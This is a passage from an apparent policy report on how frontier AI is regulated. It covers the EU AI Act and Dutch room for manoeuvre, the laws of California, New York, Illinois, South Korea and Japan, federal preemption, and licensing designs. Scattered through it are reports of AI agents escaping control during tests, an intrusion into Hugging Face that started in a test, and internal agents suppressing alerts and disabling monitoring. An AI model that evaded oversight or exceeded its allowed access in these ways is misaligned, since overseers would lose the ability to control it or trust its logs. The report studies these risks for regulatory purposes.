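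The gap did not affect the supervision of frontier models, which never depended on a Dutch authority. But it meant that no Dutch supervisor could fine a Dutch company under the Act for breaking one of the bans. Other laws still applied. For example, the AP can act under privacy law when a system misuses personal data, and victims can go to court. But court cases are slow and expensive, and people do not always know that an AI system was involved. The new ban on sexual images has the same weakness wherever the national authorities that are supposed to enforce it have no formal mandate.

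### How much room is left for stricter Dutch rules

The Act leaves member states very little room to set their own rules for the models themselves. The EU adopted it to create a single market, and its preamble says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. A Dutch law that required a licence before a company could sell a frontier model in the Netherlands would almost certainly conflict with this. The EU treaties let a country introduce stricter rules than the common ones if new scientific evidence reveals a problem specific to that country, but the rules must protect the environment or the working environment, and the Commission must approve them. Frontier models pose much the same risks in the Netherlands as in other member states, so this exception is unlikely to apply.

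The Netherlands has more room to act on national security, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It can therefore set its own conditions for its armed forces and intelligence services. It might also be able to bar a model from the systems that run the power grid, but it would have to show that the measure serves security and goes no further than necessary, because invoking national security is not enough for the EU's Court of Justice. Clingendael's proposed licence for autonomous machines would be fairly safe from legal challenge for military drones, but not for civil ones.

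The Act also leaves some choices to member states. They can go further than the Act in protecting workers when employers use AI and in restricting police use of facial recognition. The government could also refuse to buy any model that independent experts have not tested. This would need no new law, as long as it followed the rules on public procurement, and it would put pressure on developers if several countries did the same.

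National governments could also legislate on liability. The EU shelved its plan for separate AI liability rules, which leaves part of the subject to national law, although common EU rules on defective products cover software. Dassen's proposal for compulsory insurance has a better chance than a licence would, but the cabinet would still have to argue that the obstacle it creates to trade is justified.

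The Act's effect on national rules is least certain for training. If the Act does not cover development before release, as Benifei and his colleagues say, it is harder to argue that it stops a member state from regulating a large training run in a data centre on its own territory. If the Commission is right that its powers begin in the testing phase, the Netherlands has less freedom to do so. A Dutch cabinet that wanted to require notice of such runs could use this uncertainty to its advantage, though they are rare in the Netherlands for now.

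A Dutch government that wants stricter rules for models sold in the Netherlands will mostly have to get the EU to adopt them. To change the duties or add a licence, the Commission must make a new proposal, and the European Parliament and a large majority of member states must agree to it. Lowering the compute threshold is easier, because the Commission can do it alone unless the Parliament or the member states object.

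## Disclosure and audit laws in the United States and Asia

Three American states have taken much the same approach as the EU. A developer may build and release a frontier model without permission, but it has to publish how it manages the risks and report serious incidents. Many of the companies have their offices and engineers in places that these laws cover directly and European law reaches only indirectly. South Korea and Japan have national laws that require less.

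| Law | Who has the main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that verify or audit AI | Government Operations Agency | None for a developer that does not take part | SB 813 in January 2027 |
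| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Independent auditors and the attorney general | $3 million per violation | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models, for the safety duties | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, less than 20,000 euros | January 2026, with fines from 2027 at the earliest |
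| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Everyone who develops or uses AI in business | The national government | None | September 2025 |

### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later refinement, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold. The dense model with 100 billion parameters that fell just short of the EU's threshold would need about eleven times as much training text to come under SB 53. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year.

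A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

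A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, but the law sets no minimum for what the company must promise in it, which gives companies a reason to be vague. The attorney general can enforce a promise to stop a test as soon as a model attacks an outside system, but can enforce very little if the company promises only to consider appropriate measures.

SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act on internal deployment. A large developer in California has to assess the catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. It normally sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The public cannot request these summaries. The law does not mention foreign governments among the bodies to which California may pass incident reports, so the Dutch government would have to learn of a problem from the US federal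 government or the company.

The law also protects employees who report a danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents and they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. These provisions would not protect an engineer who warned a European regulator.

The most serious gap in SB 53 is in its rules on reporting incidents. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was injured in the intrusion at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it had no duty to report it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to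 require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security. OpenAI had opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024.

### The first test of enforcement

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is low. The attorney general can seek up to one million dollars for each violation, which is 0.005 per cent of turnover for a developer with a turnover of 20 billion dollars. The EU can fine the same company up to 3 per cent, or 600 million dollars, and penalties under SB 53 would approach that amount only after hundreds of violations.

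California also has a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Even so, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion, which he called the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety.

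Bonta bases his two claims on California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is asking for 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's million, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting eighty incidents would cost each of the two named defendants 200,000 dollars, while counting a million misled customers would cost each 2.5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for.

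According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also mentions more than 80 cases, reported by OpenAI itself, in which agents escaped the company's control during tests. Some of these may not have been cyber attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

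There is otherwise little public evidence of how well companies comply with SB 53. Bonta's office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). From January 2027 the state must publish yearly reports on incidents and employees' warnings, but these will contain only anonymous totals, so readers will not be able to tell which companies have repeated incidents.

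### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to SB 53, but it began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban, and it lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York therefore judges whether a company has kept its promises and told the truth, rather than whether its model is safe enough to release.

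New York's main addition is a permanent supervisor. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work. The office cannot refuse a registration on safety grounds, so registration is not a licence. But its staff will follow the same few companies from year to year, whereas California relies on an emergency agency and a prosecutor with many other duties. New York also gives companies less time than California to report an incident.

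### Auditors in California and Illinois

So far, a developer's framework mostly contains what the developer says about itself. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that could help outsiders check these claims. According to CIO Dive, a trade news site, SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

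SB 813 is voluntary for developers. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says that a state agency will run the scheme and that it takes effect on 1 January. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the new organisations as "super-auditors" that can assess whether a model goes beyond what the law requires. A developer might want such an assessment to show to customers or insurers, but one with something to hide can decline to be assessed.

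The registry is for audits that other laws require. According to an analysis of an early version of AB 1405 by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), the bill's minimum standards would apply to AI audits under any state statute. SB 53 does not require an audit, so California now has a system for recognising auditors but does not require frontier model developers to hire one.

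Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, and the first to require independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will need an audit every year from 1 January 2028. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day, and the protection of employees starts a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

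### How an audit would run

Suppose a developer's framework promises that engineers will not use a new model internally until the company has tested the model's ability to attack computer networks. The developer first hires an auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

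The auditor would then probably turn each promise into something it can check. For this one, it would look up when the company ran the test and when the first engineer got access to the model, read the decision to approve internal use, and interview the people who made that decision. It would do the same for a sample of other promises. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report must describe where the developer complied and where it did not, and give recommendations. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

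An audit of this kind can catch a company that skips its own tests, which is very useful after a summer in which several developers failed to use safeguards they knew about. It is much less suited to judging whether the company's promises are good enough. DLA Piper quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with the rules on frameworks, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

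The auditor also depends on the developer's records. According to the Californian complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a log shows no alerts, an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether nothing happened or a model removed the evidence. The auditor would need to test the monitoring system itself, for example by staging an incident and checking whether it triggers an alert.

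A yearly audit is also slow. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so an audit at the end of that year would have partly covered models the company had already replaced. The main attraction of embedded evaluators is their continuous access, which would suit the technology better.

There is also little agreement on what auditors should measure. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, said that lawmakers have to define this first. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both concerns are justified. The Illinois rule on financial interests stops an auditor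 from owning shares in its client, but the auditor will still want the client to hire it again next year. A state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and charging the developer.

Illinois has until 2028 to settle such questions. Lawmakers postponed the start by a year and, after objections from Anthropic and others, added protocols for protecting company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Those protocols may be necessary, but they could leave very little in the public summary. Dutch ministries could ask for the full audit report before they buy a model.

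### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four steps. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems
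- have an internal team check that these controls work, and fix any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports

The steps are sensible, and the third goes further than the law in California or New York. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. None of the four steps requires a company to publish anything, either. The Accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, the government cannot fine a company for ignoring them.

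The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect. Bonta's suit argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a company that signs a public promise in the White House and then breaks it risks the same kind of claim. The companies' cooperation could also raise competition concerns, because they have agreed to meet regularly and set standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits that accuse AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

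Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

### Whether federal law should override the states

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. The Trump administration has sought it for AI since 2025, but Congress has not yet enacted it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

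In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband subsidies from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The proposal would have let states keep general laws on fraud and the protection of consumers and children, so Bonta's claim of unfair competition might have survived, but SB 53 would not have.

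The US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one before any court had ruled. Political pressure can therefore weaken a state law before a court has tested the legal argument against it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says that neither the president nor a federal agency can abolish state laws on their own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He is right that an executive order is not enough, but a court could still strike down a state law for burdening trade between states.

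The industry's main argument is cost. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and states passed 131 of them in 2025 alone.

The argument is weak for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois so similar that they form a de facto national standard. These laws place the main burden on companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue, so Schruers's concern about small businesses hardly applies. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, although several business groups opposed it or demanded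 changes. California does accept the general case for uniform rules, since SB 53 overrides any recent city ordinances on the subject and lets companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard.

A better argument for a federal law than cost is that catastrophic risks cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence services and testing experts that states lack. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, also wants the federal government to deal with such risks. The two sides disagree about whether a federal law should set a minimum or a maximum for state rules.

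In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft that offered strict federal rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Licensed auditors would have inspected large developers every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These rules are considerably stricter than those in Illinois. But like the freeze, they would have expired after three years, and Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

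Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill's requirements a minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

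The November 2026 elections made Trahan's version more likely to pass the House, where the Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats from January. They also won the Senate, but they are short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. No speaker at the December debate expected a comprehensive law within a year. The state laws will therefore probably remain the only binding American rules specifically for frontier developers for most of 2027.

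### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California for its safety duties. The duties apply only if the model is also among the most advanced and poses a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law also covers AI in sensitive uses, such as medical care and hiring, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

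Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea to receive the ministry's questions and orders. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that neglects the safety duties is fined only if it then ignores the order. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, and the government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. This gives companies time to learn the rules, but it also means that the first year provides almost no evidence of whether they would obey an unwelcome order.

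Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage the development and use of AI. The act created a strategic headquarters led by the prime minister and calls on companies to cooperate with government policy. It has no compute threshold and no fines. If AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and advise the company. Japanese ministries have long steered domestic industries through such advice, which companies tend to follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. An American developer with few staff in Tokyo has less reason to follow it. If such a company refused, the government would have to rely on other laws or on its power as a customer.

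## Licences and approval before training or release

The American state laws let developers release a frontier model without prior approval and hold them accountable afterwards. Licensing requires developers to get approval first and to wait until the authority decides. Neither the EU nor any American state has such a rule for frontier models, although politicians and companies have discussed one since 2023.

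The main reason for a licensing system is that money cannot repair some harm. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the damage afterwards. That assumption holds for an explosion at a chemical plant but not for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies warn about. The article therefore calls on Congress to create a licensing system before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public.

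### What a government could license

A government can license the developer, the training run or the release, and it can combine them.

A licence for the developer works like a banking licence. A company that shows it has good security, competent staff and procedures for incidents may then train and release models without seeking approval for each one. This form of licensing takes the least work to administer, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

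When an authority licenses a training run, it has no model to test yet, so it has to judge the company's plans and precautions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Anderljung and others, gives two precedents from the United States. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

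Licensing a model's release is like approving a medicine, in that the authority can examine the finished product. By then, however, someone may have stolen the model, or it may have caused harm during testing.

### An application from start to finish

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed design for combining the last two, based mainly on US aircraft certification. Suppose a country adopts this design with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

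The amount of compute a company plans to use for training triggers the procedure. The company applies for authorisation to train and describes the model, the timetable, how capable it expects the model to become during training, and its safety and security measures. The authority verifies these measures. After the incidents of summer 2026, it would probably want to know how well the company isolates its test computers from the internet.

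During training, the authority writes a list of requirements for release, and the company proposes an experiment to test each one. One requirement might be that customers cannot use the model to break into a corporate network. The company also tests intermediate versions of the model. If one is suddenly far more capable than the company predicted in its application, the authority has a reason to step in.

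After training, the company carries out the experiments and the authority checks them. The company then presents the results in a safety case, which must explain why the test scores support the company's claim that the model is safe enough, rather than just list them.

For the requirement about networks, a company could argue that its model cannot carry out such an attack, or that the model can but safeguards keep customers from using this ability. The first argument is simpler, but it became much harder to make in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated attack on a company network. The second requires the company to predict how inventive attackers will be, and testers' failure to find a way around a safeguard does not prove that there is none. Safety cases therefore become harder to write as models improve. They come from older safety-critical industries,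 and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI need rethinking.

The authority then rejects the model, approves it, or approves it with conditions. In *Certified Safe*, an approved model gets a "deployment card", which states how the company may offer the model and which precautions the company must maintain. The card could, for example, limit the model to vetted customers and forbid the company to publish the weights. If a later incident disproves part of the safety case, the authority should be able to suspend or withdraw the approval.

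### What medicines can and cannot teach

Medicines are the most familiar example of approval before sale. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to object. A 1962 law extended that period to 180 days and also required trials to test whether the drug works. *Certified Safe*, which tells this history, suggests that AI may be where medicine was shortly before the disaster.

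The history of medicine approval is a good argument against letting companies choose their own tests. It is less useful as a model for the procedure, partly because AI companies release new models so quickly. If a 180-day period had started when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it would have ended on 4 October, and by then the company had released two successors. A medicine also stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their models, so the authority would have to decide which changes require a new application. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem that does not arise in clinical trials of medicines.

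The comparison with drug approval fails most clearly during testing and after release. An untested drug in a closed laboratory poses little danger to anyone outside, but the intrusion at Hugging Face began in a test. Pathogen laboratories are a better comparison for that stage. After release, a medicine can be recalled. FDA inspectors travelled around the country in 1937 and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the medicine, but nobody could recover all the copies of an open-weight model.

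### American proposals since 2023

Anderljung and his co-authors proposed requiring a licence to release advanced models widely, and possibly to develop them. They considered licensing justified only for the most dangerous activities, and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. According to *Certified Safe*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who publicly supported some form of approval.

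Later bills would require less. In 2024 a group of U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which proposed an AI Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would forbid the release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme and hands over code, training data or weights on request. Developers who did not comply would be fined at least a million dollars a day.

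The bill requires the developer to take part in the tests but does not require the model to pass them, so it falls short of a licence. It leaves licensing to a plan that the energy secretary would send to Congress within 360 days. A bill that Senator Blackburn's office published in March 2026 includes a similar programme. In July Senator Mark Warner proposed that developers give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Warner's office (2026) describes this as mandatory testing before deployment.

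The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the assessors of AI developers rather than the developers themselves. Private organisations would need a licence from the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers, those with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh it. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives assessors a reason to be strict that ordinary auditors lack. But weighing expected benefits against a small chance of disaster is largely guesswork, and two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

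Several proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model without making the developer apply for permission first. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes such a power in the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports one in a Senate draft, and *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA) describes the version that Anthropic circulated in October.

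| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September | The federal government | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

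These proposals differ most from a licence when the authority is slow or unsure, because the model then goes ahead, whereas a licence would keep it off the market. Anthropic's draft sets the strictest conditions for the government to meet, because the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

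None of this has become law. The Senate draft also contained a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state laws. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Less than two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* reported that the negotiations had halted (Everett and Gold, 2026).

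### What OpenAI asked for

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would apply only to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cyber security and incident reporting, and urged it to act before it adjourned. Lehane also wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI also wants systems to pass evaluations before deployment.

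Lehane wants developers to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", but he does not propose giving an agency the power to reject the demonstration. This is a significant request from a company that would have to obey the rules, but it falls short of a licence, which restrains a company only if someone else can refuse to grant it.

On 28 September OpenAI went further and said that safety cases should be required before frontier training continues. In August it had already voluntarily paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, whereas under a training licence an authority would make that decision.

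### China's filing system

China has the main prior approval system now in operation. It covers generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The provider carries out a security assessment and files the service through the local cyberspace authority, and the national Cyberspace Administration publishes the result. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register the app locally. Services must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert.

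This works much like a licence, although the rules call it a filing. The authorities may take down a service that has not filed, especially if it has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores also have to check for compliance.

According to Cui (2025), the total number of filings rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, with another 435 apps registered locally. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 72 new filings and 49 new registrations in March and April 2026. Adding these to the totals for the end of February gives 868 filings and 530 registrations.

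Most of these are not frontier models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reports that 109 of the 201 models registered in Beijing are adaptations of already registered models, and 80 serve a particular industry. The figures do show that a state can approve AI products in large numbers without halting the industry.

China's rules show little about whether approval before release can prevent a catastrophe, because the assessment is mainly about content. China's technical standard of 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and the rights of individuals. Chambers' example of enforcement is the prosecution of a chatbot's founder over pornographic content. The duty to file applies only to public services, so a developer can train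 a model and use it internally without filing anything. A Western government could copy the two-tier procedure, in which apps built on an approved model get a lighter check, but it would have to develop the tests for catastrophic risk itself.

### How a compute threshold ages

Most licensing proposals use training compute to decide who has to apply. A fixed threshold gradually loses its meaning, because developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold for systemic risk) takes this much after *t* years:

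compute = 10^25 ÷ 3^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a company could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years later using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a threshold of 10^25. At the same rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American bills, would take 10^25 after about two years and a month.

The compute used in the largest training runs is growing more than fourfold a year, according to *Certified Safe*. A model that was at the frontier when the threshold took effect would soon be ordinary, but any new model trained with as much compute would still need a licence. The threshold also misses some models that are as dangerous as those it was meant to catch.

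The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to review the threshold at least every two years and take gains in efficiency into account, but allows it only to raise the threshold, even though such gains are a reason to lower it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows change in either direction, but only if Congress approves each new definition by law. The European Commission's power to adjust its own threshold is better suited to keeping a threshold up to date.

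Even a well-maintained threshold mostly delays the spread of a given capability, because its cost will eventually fall until many more companies can afford it. The delay is still valuable if others use it. Lehane cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman on a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use the best models to repair important systems before attackers have comparable ones. A licence could lengthen that period, but defenders would still have to make the repairs.

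### Who benefits and who can judge

When OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that the company wanted to hold back competitors as well as prevent a catastrophe. The suspicion is reasonable, but a threshold that only the largest developers reach would have little effect on small companies. *Certified Safe* estimated that the most capable models cost more than 100 million dollars to train in 2024 and would cost a billion by 2027, so applying for a licence would add little to the expense.

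Licensing would most disadvantage a company that reaches the threshold for the first time, as a European developer might, because it would have no record with the authority and few staff who had written a safety case. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests subsidies and other support for such companies. Incumbents would also have more influence over the tests, because the authority would need to consult people who have built frontier models, most of whom work for incumbents.

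The shortage of expertise is the more serious objection. Anderljung and his co-authors warn that a regulator that knows much less than the companies may end up serving their interests, and suggest measures such as a waiting period before former staff can work in the industry. The number of decisions is manageable. If ten developers each released three models a year, an authority would decide thirty cases a year, and Britain's institute tested more than thirty models in its first two years. But unlike a testing institute, which can publish an inconclusive result, a licensing authority has to approve or refuse each model. It would be better for a parliament to decide in advance how much doubt is acceptable than to leave that to officials under pressure from a company about to release a model.

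### Models that stay inside and models that spread

A release licence does not apply to a model that the company only uses itself. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so internal use does not count. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the government order a shutdown, also covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies' own procedures can also cover internal use incompletely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, applies to models released externally, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

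*Certified Safe* identifies unauthorised internal use as one of the main problems for any approval system, because an authority cannot easily detect it. The measures it proposes include tracking large amounts of computing power and protecting employees who report violations. Approval before internal use is at least practical. According to Lehane, OpenAI required Astra to pass an evaluation of its alignment (whether the model pursues what its operators intend) before wider use within the company. A government could require the same of every frontier developer and have its own experts check the result.

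That would still come too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Only a licence for the training run could do that, by setting conditions for how the company isolates and monitors a model from the start.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so the authority has only one chance to get the decision right. It should also test the model without its safeguards. Approval is therefore harder to obtain than for a closed model with the same capabilities. Lehane objects to turning safety policy into "open-weights policy by another name", and notes that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. If so, most of them would not need a licence. The few that did would face a real disadvantage, but it would result from their irreversible release. A stronger objection is that a licence in one country does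 not stop people there from downloading a model published in another.

### The Dutch view of prior testing

In June 2026 the Christian Democrats asked Aerdts about reports that AI models break the law on a large scale. She found this worrying, but said that not all AI systems have to be tested in advance, according to Security.NL.

Supporters of licensing would agree with her. Not every translation app needs official approval, and Anderljung and his co-authors wanted to reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities. Her remark leaves open whether the few models at the frontier should need approval. Clingendael's proposed licence for autonomous machines would not cover those models.

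If the Dutch cabinet came to favour requiring approval before training or release, it would have to pursue this at EU level. The EU could enforce a licence for release much more easily than one for training.

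## Control of chips, computing power and access to models

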